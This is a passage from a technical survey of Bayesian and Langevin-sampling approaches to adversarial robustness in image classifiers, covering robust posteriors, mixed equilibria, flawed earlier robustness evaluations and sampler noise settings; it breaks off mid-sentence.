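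Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, prove that in general no joint distribution has both the learner's conditional and the generator's. A joint distribution with the learner's conditional must equal exp(−L) · p(θ) times some function g of the two datasets. To give the generator's conditional as well, g would have to contain exp(2L), which depends on θ, but g depends only on the datasets. The only exception is a loss that splits into one part that depends on θ and another that depends on D', in which case the same perturbation is worst for every model.

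In the NeurIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), the first reviewer objects that the paper does not analyze the joint posterior, which leaves it unclear what distribution over the learner the algorithm reaches. The reviewer also asks whether the iteration is sure to converge, and cites *Bayesian GAN* (Saatci and Wilson, 2017) as a close precedent. *Bayesian GAN* samples the weights of both networks in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones.

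The chain still has a long-run distribution despite the conflict. In the two-model example, it visits A and B equally often, but the perturbation fools the model 10% of the time when the pair is recorded just after the learner's move and 90% of the time when it is recorded just after the generator's. The averaged prediction from such a chain is still well defined, but calling the collected parameters posterior samples implies a justification they lack. Arce and colleagues limit their criticism in the same way and make no claim about how well the algorithm works in practice.

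According to the reviews, the method did slightly better than other defences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and on traffic signs. But one reviewer thought two of the plots showed little advantage, and slightly worse accuracy for small perturbations. The experiments used five samples of the model parameters.

### A posterior with a random attack inside

One way to avoid incompatible conditionals is to write down a joint distribution first, as *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction* (2023) does for clean inputs, attacked inputs, labels and parameters. Arce and colleagues introduce a stochastic channel, a conditional distribution p(x' | x, θ) that describes how an attacker might alter an input, and then consider two defences.

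The reactive defence trains on clean data as usual. At test time it treats the original input as unknown and averages over the inputs that the channel could have turned into the one received. This is a Bayesian relative of purification, which tries to remove a perturbation before classifying. With their implementation, a prediction on MNIST took over a thousand times as long as usual. The proactive defence builds the channel into training. It assumes that each training label depends on an unobserved perturbed input, which gives the robust posterior

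p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ E[ p(yᵢ | x'ᵢ, θ) ]

where the expectation is over the channel. The perturbed inputs have disappeared into the average, so θ is the only unknown left, and a change in θ changes the channel and the posterior together.

Ordinary adversarial training is a limiting case. If the channel always returns the worst perturbation, the average becomes the probability of the label at that point. Maximizing the posterior under a flat prior then recovers the min-max problem. According to Arce and colleagues, the earlier approach of Gallego and colleagues covers only classification, including in its journal version, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024). The framework of Arce and colleagues also handles regression.

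The robust posterior emphasizes harmful perturbations only if the channel does. Since p(y | x', θ) is exp(−L), the penalty for one example is −log E[exp(−L)], and small losses dominate this average. A model can therefore have a low penalty by doing well on only some of the possible perturbations. In the five-perturbation example with a uniform channel, the penalty is 0.94, well below the average loss of 1.54.

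Suppose the channel is the Gibbs density at temperature 1, which is proportional to exp(L). The factors exp(L) and exp(−L) cancel inside the expectation, and the penalty becomes

log( average of exp(L) over S(x) )

This is the soft maximum from the discussion of Gibbs densities, and it equals 2.60 in the example. At temperature 1, it therefore has an exact Bayesian interpretation as the negative log likelihood when a Gibbs attacker has altered the input.

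An attack that raises the loss normally uses the true label y, but the channel in the framework depends only on x and θ. When the attack uses y, the robust likelihood is no longer a probability distribution over labels. Suppose there are two classes and two equally available perturbations, and the model gives the first class a probability of 0.9 under one perturbation and 0.5 under the other. With a Gibbs attacker who knows the label, the robust likelihood is 0.64 for the first class and 0.17 for the second, which add up to only 0.81. The density over θ remains well defined, but it is better described as a distribution built from a loss than as a posterior in the strict sense. The experiments of Arce and colleagues have the same mismatch, since their learned attacker takes the label as an input.

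### Fitting the robust posterior without a chain

Arce and colleagues approximate the robust posterior with variational inference instead of sampling it with SGLD. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the target. They use Gaussians with independent parameters, which can describe the spread around one solution but cannot represent several separate solutions. For convenience, they also replace the logarithm of the average probability with the average of the logarithm. The penalty then becomes the average loss under the channel, which is never smaller than the original penalty. For the Gibbs channel in the five-perturbation example, the penalty rises from 2.60 to 3.51, so training is more conservative than the posterior it approximates.

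They tested the approach on MNIST, with attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 2. The table shows the percentage of test images the network classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 96 | 6 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87 | 14 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks plus Gaussian noise | 96 | 67 |
| One-step attacks plus Gaussian noise, no clean half | 84 | 58 |
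| Mixture of noise and several one-step attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Half clean, half attacks from a learned network | 96 | 60 |
| Clean inputs only, with the reactive defence at test time | 89 | 81 |

Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raises accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, which Arce and colleagues attribute to the stochastic channel. The noise clearly matters, but the deterministic baseline is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks overfit to them, and random noise may simply prevent this. Jagatap and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with deterministic multi-step PGD and reached 73% accuracy under a 40-step attack with the same Euclidean limit. The networks and training details differ, but the comparison suggests that training on a stronger deterministic attack can work about as well as training on a weak noisy one. The result for the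 learned attacker, a separate network that generates perturbations and trains against the classifier, is more distinctive because the classifier reached 60% accuracy under PGD without training on any gradient attack.

Liu et al. (2019), in *Adv-BNN*, also learn a distribution over parameters under attack, by training a Bayesian neural network on the min-max problem. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.035, they report 14% higher accuracy under PGD than adversarial training and an earlier method that adds random noise inside the network. Langevin sampling is only one way to get a distribution of robust models, and the better-documented experiments use variational methods. Comparing the two directly on the same robust posterior would show whether the Langevin chain's ability to represent irregular distributions helps here.

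### What the coupled loop samples

The Gibbs channel also answers the question for SGLD. Consider a loop that draws x' exactly from the Gibbs density p_τ for the current θ, takes one very small SGLD step on θ, and then draws x' again. Because θ barely moves between draws, its drift is the average gradient E[∇L] under p_τ. That average is the exact gradient of the soft maximum at temperature τ, written here as S_τ. The chain therefore targets

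p(θ) · exp( −Σ S_τ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) )

where the sum is over the training examples. At τ = 1 this is the robust posterior with a Gibbs channel. As τ approaches zero, S_τ approaches the worst-case loss, and the target becomes the prior times the lowest probability that the model gives to each true label anywhere in S(x). In both cases the distribution is perfectly well defined, even though the attacked data depend on θ. The temperature τ applies only to the perturbations. The noise on θ still has temperature 1, so a nearly deterministic attack is compatible with a wide distribution of models.

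The conclusion depends on the timing of the updates. Ye and Zhu's ideal algorithm uses the same two densities but draws θ from its full conditional before changing the data, and it reaches a different distribution. The difference is easy to calculate in an example with one parameter θ, one clean input x = 0 and a flat prior. The loss is (θ − x')²/2, where x' is the perturbed input, and the attacker's score is the loss minus 1.5x'², at temperature 1.

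Given θ, the attacker's density is a Gaussian with mean −θ/2 and variance 1/2, so it tends to put x' on the other side of zero from θ. Given x', the learner's density is a Gaussian with mean x' and variance 1. The long-run variance of θ is:

| Procedure | Variance of θ |
|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1.00 |
| New x' after every very small step on θ | 0.67 |
| New x' after θ has moved halfway to its new mean | 0.93 |
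| New x' after a full draw of θ | 2.00 |

With very small steps, the attacker responds before θ can settle near any one perturbation, so θ is in effect sampled using the soft maximum of the loss. Here the soft maximum is 0.75θ² plus a constant, which curves more steeply than the clean loss of 0.5θ², so the distribution of θ is narrower than on clean data. With full draws, θ jumps close to x', the attacker then moves x' to the other side, and θ follows. The resulting variance is three times as large as with very small steps. Anyone using the variance to measure confidence in a prediction would therefore get very different results from the two schedules, even though they look like minor variants of one algorithm.

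The small-step result applies to training methods that take one parameter step per attack, provided α is small enough and the input sampler draws from p_τ. The samplers described earlier do not draw from p_τ. A perturbation at the true maximum would also work in place of a sample from p_τ, by the same theorem that justifies ordinary adversarial training. For perturbations between these two cases, the average force on θ need not be the gradient of any function. The chain may still settle into a stable distribution, but there is then no formula for it and no reason to expect it to be a posterior.

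Mixing clean and attacked inputs changes the target but does not cause this problem. If both versions of each image have full weight, the target includes the clean loss plus the soft maximum for every image. This counts each image twice and makes the distribution narrower than N independent examples would justify. Weighting each version by one half avoids the double counting.

### Mixed equilibria

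In the small-step loop, the attacker sees the current θ before choosing x'. An attacker may instead know only how the defender chooses models. In the two-model example, an attacker who knows the defender's fixed model can always fool it with one of the two perturbations. If the defender chooses A or B at random for each prediction and hides the choice, no perturbation succeeds more than half the time.

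Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each player has a probability distribution over actions, called a mixed strategy, and neither can improve its average result by changing its own distribution while the other's stays the same. With q for the distribution over models and r for the distribution over perturbations, the problem becomes

min over q, max over r of E[ L(θ, x', y) ], with θ drawn from q and x' drawn from r independently

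The average loss is linear in each of q and r, even if the loss is an irregular function of θ and x'. An equilibrium therefore exists under mild conditions, such as a continuous loss and closed, bounded sets of choices. The original min-max problem over single points need not have an equilibrium.

Langevin sampling is useful here because of what happens when each player also receives a bonus for entropy, weighted by τ. The best response to the other player is then a Gibbs distribution:

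q(θ) ∝ exp( −E_r[L] / τ )

r(x') ∝ exp( E_q[L] / τ )

These formulas resemble Ye and Zhu's conditionals, but each player responds to the average over the other's distribution, not to the latest draw. The two densities therefore don't have to be conditionals of one joint distribution. At equilibrium, θ and x' are independent. In the one-parameter example with τ = 1, the equilibrium distribution of θ has variance 1, the same as on clean data, because θ is as likely to be positive as negative and the perturbations average to zero. The small-step loop gave a variance of 0.67 because its attacker responded to the sign of the current θ.

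The equilibrium is thus closer to the second uncertainty of Gallego and colleagues, in which the attacker does not know the model, than the coupled loop is. To approach the equilibrium, a training algorithm would have to compute each attack against the average loss of many sampled models, and compute each parameter step using perturbations that do not depend on the particle being updated.

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2019) developed this approach for generative adversarial networks in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*. The generator and discriminator are the two players, and each has a distribution over its own parameters. In each round, a player multiplies its density at each parameter setting by the exponential of that setting's average gain against the opponent's distribution, which shifts probability towards settings that did well. The gains accumulate over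 rounds, so each player's density reflects all the opponent distributions it has faced. Hsieh and colleagues prove rates of convergence to a mixed equilibrium when whole densities are updated exactly. Such densities can't be stored for a neural network, so they use SGLD to draw samples from them.

Keeping the samples from every round would still take too much memory, so the practical algorithm summarises each player's chain by a running average of its parameters. In experiments, it did better than SGD, Adam and RMSProp, which are standard optimisers that look for a single best pair of networks. But replacing a distribution with its mean removes the randomisation that defines a mixed strategy. In the two-model example, averaging the parameters of A and B would give one fixed model, which an attacker could study. The improvement could come from the noise and the averaging, both of which can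 stabilise training without any equilibrium between distributions.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same algorithm to control problems. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it receives. Here a second policy acts as the adversary. If the agent chooses action a and the adversary chooses a', the environment receives (1 − δ)a + δa', where δ sets how much influence the adversary has. The agent's policy is trained to raise the total reward and the adversary's to lower it. Both policies are neural networks whose parameters are sampled with Langevin steps, whereas an image classifier's attacker usually chooses a new perturbation for each input.

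They trained the policies on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and tested them under conditions that differed from training. The sampled method consistently outperformed existing two-player methods across several environments. It was also more robust than standard algorithms when δ = 0. The adversary cannot affect the agent's actions in that setting, so the advantage must come from how the agent's own parameters are trained rather than from an equilibrium with the adversary.

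## Whether averaging over sampled parameters resists attack

The methods in the previous section sampled θ while training on attacked inputs. When θ is instead sampled from a posterior fitted to clean data alone, averaging predictions over many draws provably resists attack in an idealised case. In practice, averaged networks are about as vulnerable as ordinary ones to attacks that correctly target the averaged prediction.

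### Why gradients might cancel

Images of digits fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel settings. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, model them as lying on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than that space. If a network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, an attack can raise the loss only by moving an image off it.

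The training data don't constrain how the network's output changes off the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for any slope off the surface at x, one infinitely wide network fits the data perfectly with that slope and another does so with the opposite slope. If the posterior gives both networks the same probability, their slopes cancel in the average, even though an attacker could exploit either network alone.

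To show that the probabilities do balance, they assume that the surface is flat (a linear subspace), that the weights have independent normal priors, and that the network is infinitely wide. The network's output then follows a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Its average at x is a weighted sum of terms K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input, where the kernel K measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. In the simplest case K is g(x · xᵢ) for a smooth function g, and its slope in a direction v is

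g′(x · xᵢ) · (v · xᵢ)

If v is perpendicular to the surface, v · xᵢ is zero for every training input, so the whole sum has zero slope regardless of the amount of data. Ample data matter for the slope of the loss along the surface, which is zero only if the network fits well everywhere on the surface.

Symmetry gives the same result for a network of any size, not just an infinitely wide one. Reflecting the input space across the flat surface leaves the training inputs where they are and does not change a normal prior with equal variance for all the input weights. The posterior therefore gives a slope and its reverse equal probability, so the average slope is zero. But the argument requires the exact posterior, because a chain that stays near one solution may never visit the mirror-image networks that would cancel its slope.

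In the 2022 preprint of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on inputs along a line in the plane, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample networks with one hidden layer. With 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise in the labels, compared with 0.123 for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With 16 units, it was between 0.056 and 0.113, compared with 0.434. They take the decline with width as support for the theorem. But if the prior treats the two coordinates alike, the exact average is zero at every width, so the remaining slopes more likely measure how far the sampler was from the exact posterior.

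### A flat average can still fall

A zero slope at x does not imply that the prediction stays correct at a distance from x. Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely networks, A and B. At a distance v off the surface, A gives the true class a score of 2 + 10v and B gives it 2 − 10v, relative to the only other class. The probabilities of the true class are:

| v | Network A | Network B | Average |
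|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 5% | 52% |

The average is flat at v = 0 and falls on both sides, so a gradient attack that starts exactly at x has no direction to follow. PGD avoids this by starting at a random nearby point, where the gradient gives a direction.

Averaging still helps in this example, because an attacker can fool either network alone but cannot push the average below 50%. This protection depends on the networks' scores falling in opposite directions. If every network's score fell in the same direction, the average would fall too. When the data lie on a flat surface, the theorem rules out such a shared slope at right angles to the surface. Real images do not lie on a flat surface, and Bortolussi and colleagues expect the slopes to cancel only approximately on a curved one.

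They also attacked image classifiers with one hidden layer of 512 units, averaging over 50 posterior samples. The perturbation limit ε was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, and PGD ran for 15 steps. The preprint reports these percentages, where the last two columns give the share of images on which the attack failed:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
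| MNIST | SGD | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SGD | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational inference | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

HMC appears to add 53 points of robustness on MNIST and reduce clean accuracy by 7 points. In a survey of more than 1,000 networks, more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, whereas more accurate SGD networks tended to be less robust. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model, also did worse against the Bayesian networks.

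All of this depends on how strong the attacks were. The printed attack formula averages the loss gradients of the sampled networks, which is not the best way to attack an averaged prediction.

### Differentiating through the average

With M sampled networks, the defender predicts with the average probability

p̄(y | x′) = (1/M) · Σ p(y | x′, θₘ)

The attacker should therefore raise −log p̄. Write pₘ for the probability that network m gives to the true label, and Lₘ for its loss, −log pₘ. The gradient of −log p̄ is then

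Σ pₘ ∇Lₘ / Σ pₘ

Each network's weight is proportional to the probability it still gives the true label. Averaging the gradients instead weights every network equally, including those the attack has already fooled.

For example, suppose there are two classes, network A is already fooled, with p = 0.01, and network B still classifies the input correctly, with p = 0.9. The magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times that of the score gradient, and this factor is 0.99 for A and 0.1 for B. If the two score gradients have equal length, the averaged gradient weights A over B by about ten to one. The gradient of −log p̄ instead weights B, the network the attacker still has to fool, over A by about nine to one.

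The average loss is also a poor measure of whether an attack succeeds. If one network out of ten has a loss of 20 and the other nine each give the true label a probability of 95%, the average loss is above 2, but the averaged prediction still gives the true label a probability of 85.5%.

Sampling noise can make a weak attack look even weaker. An attacker who draws a few networks at each step gets only an estimate of the gradient, and taking its sign can turn a small error into a full step in the wrong direction. If a pixel's average gradient is a tenth of the spread between networks, the sign is wrong 46% of the time with one network per step, 38% with ten, and 16% with 100. FGSM computes the whole perturbation from one such estimate. Over 40 PGD steps with ten fresh networks each, the pixel moves in the right direction about 25 times and in the wrong direction about 15 times, so most of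 the noise cancels. If the defender has saved a fixed set of networks, an attacker with full access can avoid the noise by using all of them at every step.

### The errors in earlier evaluations

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three faults in the public code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness, including those in the 2020 and 2022 papers on gradient cancellation.

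The attack averaged the gradients, as in the printed formula. It also applied the softmax twice, because a Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities, while standard attack software is designed to take raw scores and apply its own softmax. With ten classes, the second softmax gives the true label a probability of 23% if the network assigned it 100%, and 8.5% if the network assigned 100% to a wrong label, so the loss can only vary between about 1.5 and 2.5.

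The third fault was numerical. Many of the networks had very large scores, and the computed gradients were exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. A zero gradient has no sign, so it gives PGD no direction. In single precision, 1 − p, where p is the top class's probability, rounds to zero when that class's score leads the others by about 17. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 to compute the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original networks.

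With these faults fixed and ε = 0.3, the HMC networks had 2.2% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD, compared with the 97.0% reported in the earlier work. For variational inference, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. The journal paper's 86.4% comes from a different setting with ε = 0.1, so the new result does not directly replace it, but the journal paper's attack also averages gradients.

Other evaluations had similar problems. A 2021 defence by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, which adds a regularisation term to training, was tested with attacks computed on one randomly chosen network, with a PGD step size of 10,000. A step that large pushes every pixel to one of its limits each time. At ε = 0.16, correcting the attack cut accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2%. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2019 comment by Zimmermann on Adv-BNN, the variational method whose 14% gain the previous section described. Adv-BNN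 was significantly less robust when Zimmermann attacked it with gradients averaged over the random parameters.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on clean data. They attacked the averaged prediction using ten posterior samples per step and measured accuracy with 100 samples. On CIFAR-10, they used function-space variational inference (FSVI) instead of HMC, which requires too much compute there.

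| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FSVI | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

One-step attacks can be misleading. In the CIFAR-10 rows, FSVI seems to add 20 points of accuracy under FGSM, but the difference under PGD is half a point.

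Attacks at these limits defeat almost any network that has not been adversarially trained, so a modest Bayesian advantage might not show. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller limits. They found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks, though accuracy varied greatly with the random seed and training settings.

The tests do not refute the theorem, which Feng and colleagues say they do not contest. Their HMC runs may not have come close to the exact posterior. They describe a chain that keeps 100 samples, one every 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual unit-variance momentum, a weight moves by about 0.02 between samples and about 0.2 over the whole kept chain, which is little if the posterior is anywhere near as wide as a standard normal prior. The results still count against the practical claim, because anyone who deploys such a network also has to rely on approximate samples.

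### How to test an averaged model

Besides attacking the loss of the average and applying the softmax only once, Feng and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Keep normalisation layers fixed during the test, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
- Watch the size of the gradients throughout the attack. They should not vanish.
- Raise ε until the model breaks. A large enough perturbation can replace the image entirely, so a model that seems to survive one probably has uninformative gradients.
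- If the model still holds, attack a single network or a few fixed samples from the posterior.
- If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
- If the system also rejects uncertain inputs, attack its uncertainty as well as its prediction.

### Tests with Langevin samplers

Two papers from 2018 tested SGLD, which Feng and colleagues did not. *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice* (Palacci and Hess, 2018) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with SGD, SGLD and variants of SGLD that rescale the noise for each parameter. SGLD reached 97.2% accuracy on clean images and 1.8% under FGSM, while SGD reached 96.0% and 2.9%. The variants scored 1.9% to 2.0% under attack.

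Palacci and Hess do not state ε, and a very large ε would defeat any network. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4% with one step at ε = 0.3. Palacci and Hess also do not state whether the attack targeted the averaged prediction, but this matters little here because an attack on anything else could only have made the networks look more robust than they were.

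Their chains also mixed poorly. Almost none of the parameters had settled into a stable distribution, and neither longer runs nor a faster decrease in step size helped. The sampled networks may therefore have been similar and had similar weaknesses, in which case their gradients would not cancel. The SGLD networks were less confident than the SGD network when shown letters instead of digits, so their predictions differed enough to flag unfamiliar images, but SGD with a fixed learning rate did this about as well.

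Wang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between networks sampled with SGLD could be used to detect attacked digits. The system did not have to classify the digits correctly. The attacker built each perturbation against a single posterior sample, and the defender measured the disagreement among 1,000 samples. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image causes more disagreement than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, makes repeated predictions with different units switched off.

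| Network the attacker used | Attack | Dropout | SGLD | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | PGD | 88.4 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| SGLD sample | PGD | 56.9 | 85.0 | 82.8 |
| SGLD sample | FGSM | 55.0 | 83.8 | 75.9 |
| Generator sample | PGD | 55.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

The last column is for the generative network that Wang and colleagues trained to imitate the SGLD samples. SGLD detected more attacks than dropout in every row. The generator fell short of SGLD when the attacker used an SGLD sample, by almost 8 points under FGSM. This qualifies the earlier claim of no loss in performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator missed some property of the posterior that matters for detection.

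The threat in this test was mild because the attacker knew only one of the networks and did not try to avoid detection. A perturbation fitted to one network will often affect others differently, which produces the disagreement that the detector is designed to detect. The description of the attack gives no value for ε. Wang and colleagues call for tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks that exploit the detection scheme.

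Feng and colleagues ran such attacks on their own networks. Their PGD+ attack spends 40 steps lowering accuracy and another 40 lowering the model's uncertainty. They tested each detector on inputs that were half clean and half attacked, and scored it by its average accuracy as it rejected more and more of the most uncertain ones. If the attack fools every prediction, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. On MNIST, dropout scored 27% and FSVI 18%, while HMC scored 60%, better than random rejection. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41%, worse than random. They conclude that all the methods failed. Sampled posteriors may therefore give somewhat better warning signals than approximations that need less computation, but not reliable ones.

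In more recent Bayesian work, Arce and colleagues accept the rebuttal. They write that robustness is not guaranteed, and cite two further papers from 2025 that demonstrate weaknesses in Bayesian models. They add that an attacker can target the whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty, as well as the predicted label.

### Sampling by the attacker

Sampling can also help an attacker who cannot see the defender's parameters and has to use surrogate networks. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri and colleagues (2020) sample the surrogates with cyclical SGLD, which repeatedly raises the step size to move the chain to a new region, then lowers it to collect samples there. The resulting attacks transfer better to unseen models.

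The cancellation argument may explain this. When the attacker averages over surrogates, slopes peculiar to one network tend to cancel, leaving the direction in which most plausible networks are weak. The unseen model probably shares that weakness. For the same reason, a defender who averages over sampled networks removes the weaknesses of individual networks but keeps the shared ones.

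## Choosing step sizes, noise levels and iteration counts

In a Langevin sampler, the ratio of noise to step size determines which distribution the chain samples, so changing one without the other can change the target. The step size also determines how accurately the chain samples that distribution and, together with the number of steps, how far it travels. Most published input samplers use far too little noise for their step size to sample the intended density, and many stop long before they could converge.

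### The temperature of an update

Many implementations use an update of the form

x' ← x' + η∇U(x') + s · z

where U is the score (the loss, perhaps minus a distance penalty), z is standard Gaussian noise and s is its standard deviation. For a density proportional to exp(U/τ), the gradient of the log density is ∇U/τ, so a Langevin step of size h is

x' ← x' + (h/τ)∇U(x') + √(2h) · z

The gradient terms match if h = ητ. The noise terms then match if s² = 2ητ, which gives the effective temperature

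τ = s² / (2η)

The formula is exact only for very small steps. If the score is quadratic with curvature κ, the long-run variance is (τ/κ)/(1 − ηκ/2), which is 11% above the target τ/κ when ηκ = 0.2.

Halving the step size η while keeping the noise level s fixed doubles the temperature. To keep the same target distribution, s must fall by a factor of √2. The iteration count K must also double for the chain to travel as far.

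ATENT and PAT reach their very low temperatures in different ways. In ATENT, Jagatap and colleagues multiply the usual noise √(2η) by a constant, so the step size cancels and τ doesn't depend on η. In PAT, Zhang and colleagues fix the noise level s at 0.001, so cutting the step size from 0.3 to 0.03 would raise the temperature tenfold with s unchanged. ATENT's convention is therefore safer for anyone tuning the step size.

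Under PAT's distance penalty alone, the noise produces hardly any exploration. It makes the final value of each pixel vary with a standard deviation of 0.0014, about a third of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their noise scale "ensures sufficient stochastic exploration within the local neighborhood". PAT's gradient clipping could also invalidate the temperature formula, but it probably takes effect rarely. The penalty contributes at most 0.6 to a gradient component, so the loss would need a slope of at least 0.95 with respect to a single pixel value to reach the clipping limit of 1.

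### Balancing noise and gradient on the input

If the sampler uses only the sign of the gradient, the gradient moves each pixel by η and the noise moves it by about √(2ητ). The attack sampler in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* runs at τ = 1, so at η = 0.01 its noise is 14 times the gradient step. The noise and the gradient step are equal when τ = η/2, which is 0.005 for this η.

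The table follows one pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign for ten steps of size 0.01, ignoring projection.

| τ | Noise per step | Chance that one step goes the wrong way | Chance of a net move the wrong way after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 47% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 41% | 24% |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 16% | 0.08% |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 1.3% | below 0.01% |

Running the chain for longer does not fix the problem in the first row. Movement from the gradient grows in proportion to K and movement from noise grows with √K, so the two are equal after 200 steps. By then the gradient alone would have moved the pixel by 2, twice the full range of pixel values.

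The small size of the allowed set is another reason to lower the temperature. A sign step treats the loss as having a slope of 1 in every pixel, so with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and τ = 1, the sampled density differs by only about 6% between the two ends of a pixel's allowed range. Practical samplers shrink the noise because full-strength noise would make the perturbations little more than random.

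With unaltered gradients, the gradient step is proportional to the slope of the loss and equals the noise where the slope is s/η, which is 0.0033 for PAT and 0.017 for ATENT's ℓ∞ version on CIFAR-10. In flatter directions, the noise is larger than the gradient step even at a temperature of one millionth, but this does little harm because both moves are tiny.

Step sizes also do not carry over between updates that use the gradient's sign and updates that use the unaltered gradient. Jagatap and colleagues took their MNIST step size for ℓ∞ attacks from TRADES, which uses the sign. On CIFAR-10 they used ten steps of size 0.007. Sign updates of that size could move a pixel by 0.07, more than twice the limit of 8/255. Their formula prescribes the unaltered gradient, which would have to average 0.45 at a pixel to move it to the limit. The trained network was robust, so the code may scale the gradient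 differently from the printed update.

### Published settings for input samplers

| Experiment | K | η | s | τ | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATENT, MNIST, ℓ2 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0007 | 10⁻⁶ | Near x |
| ATENT, MNIST, ℓ∞ | 40 | 0.01 | 0.00014 | 10⁻⁶ | Near x |
| ATENT, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 10⁻⁶ | Near x |
| ATENT, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 10 | 0.007 | 0.00012 | 10⁻⁶ | Near x |
| ATENT, CIFAR-10, smoothing test | 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 | Near x |
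| PAT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Random image |
| Gallego and colleagues, MNIST | Random | Random | √(2η) | 1 | x |

ATENT and PAT run one chain per image, with no separate burn-in. The table omits DALE because its noise is inside the sign function, so s²/(2η) does not give its temperature.

The 2020 paper by Gallego and colleagues describes its input sampler in two different ways. In the text, the sampler steps along the sign of the gradient with a step size that decays towards zero, while the pseudocode uses the gradient itself and draws one random step size for the whole chain. The number of steps K and the step size η are both random, but the description of the MNIST test doesn't give the parameters of their distributions. A decaying step size would make little difference in a chain of a few steps.

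The ATENT setting c = 1/0.0031, which Jagatap and colleagues give for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, looks like a misprint. It would limit perturbations to about a tenth of 8/255. Their MNIST value, 3.33, is 1/0.3, where 0.3 is the attack limit, so the intended CIFAR-10 value was probably 1/0.031.

For ℓ2 attacks, they chose c so that the final distance from x roughly matched the attack limit used for the baselines. This is sensible because c does not determine the distance in a short chain. With the listed CIFAR-10 step size and c = 0.08, the pull towards x removes only 15% of an initial offset in ten steps, and removing 99% would take 286 steps.

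The smoothing test is a more extreme case. Its pull toward x removes only about 1% of an offset in ten steps, while the noise builds up to a standard deviation of 0.38 per pixel. In the long run, the pull and noise alone would give a standard deviation of 2.7, far wider than the range of valid pixel values. The samples stay near x because the chain stops after ten steps, so running it longer to improve convergence would produce much larger perturbations.

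None of these papers reports an experiment that varies only the noise. The closest comparison is between two ResNet-20 ATENT models. The model with weak noise had an accuracy of 85.44% on clean images and 65.12% under PGD with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The model with strong noise had 72.10% on clean images and 64.53% under PGD with a smaller limit of 0.435. With strong noise, accuracy was thus 13 points lower on clean images, with no visible gain against PGD, though other settings may also have differed.

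The other ablations changed the importance weights, the number of steps or the timing of the clipping. Setting s to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would be more informative, though it would probably change very little at temperatures near one millionth.

### Scaling the noise on the parameters

Training code usually averages the loss over a batch. With r for the learning rate on this mean loss, an implementation that adds noise has the update

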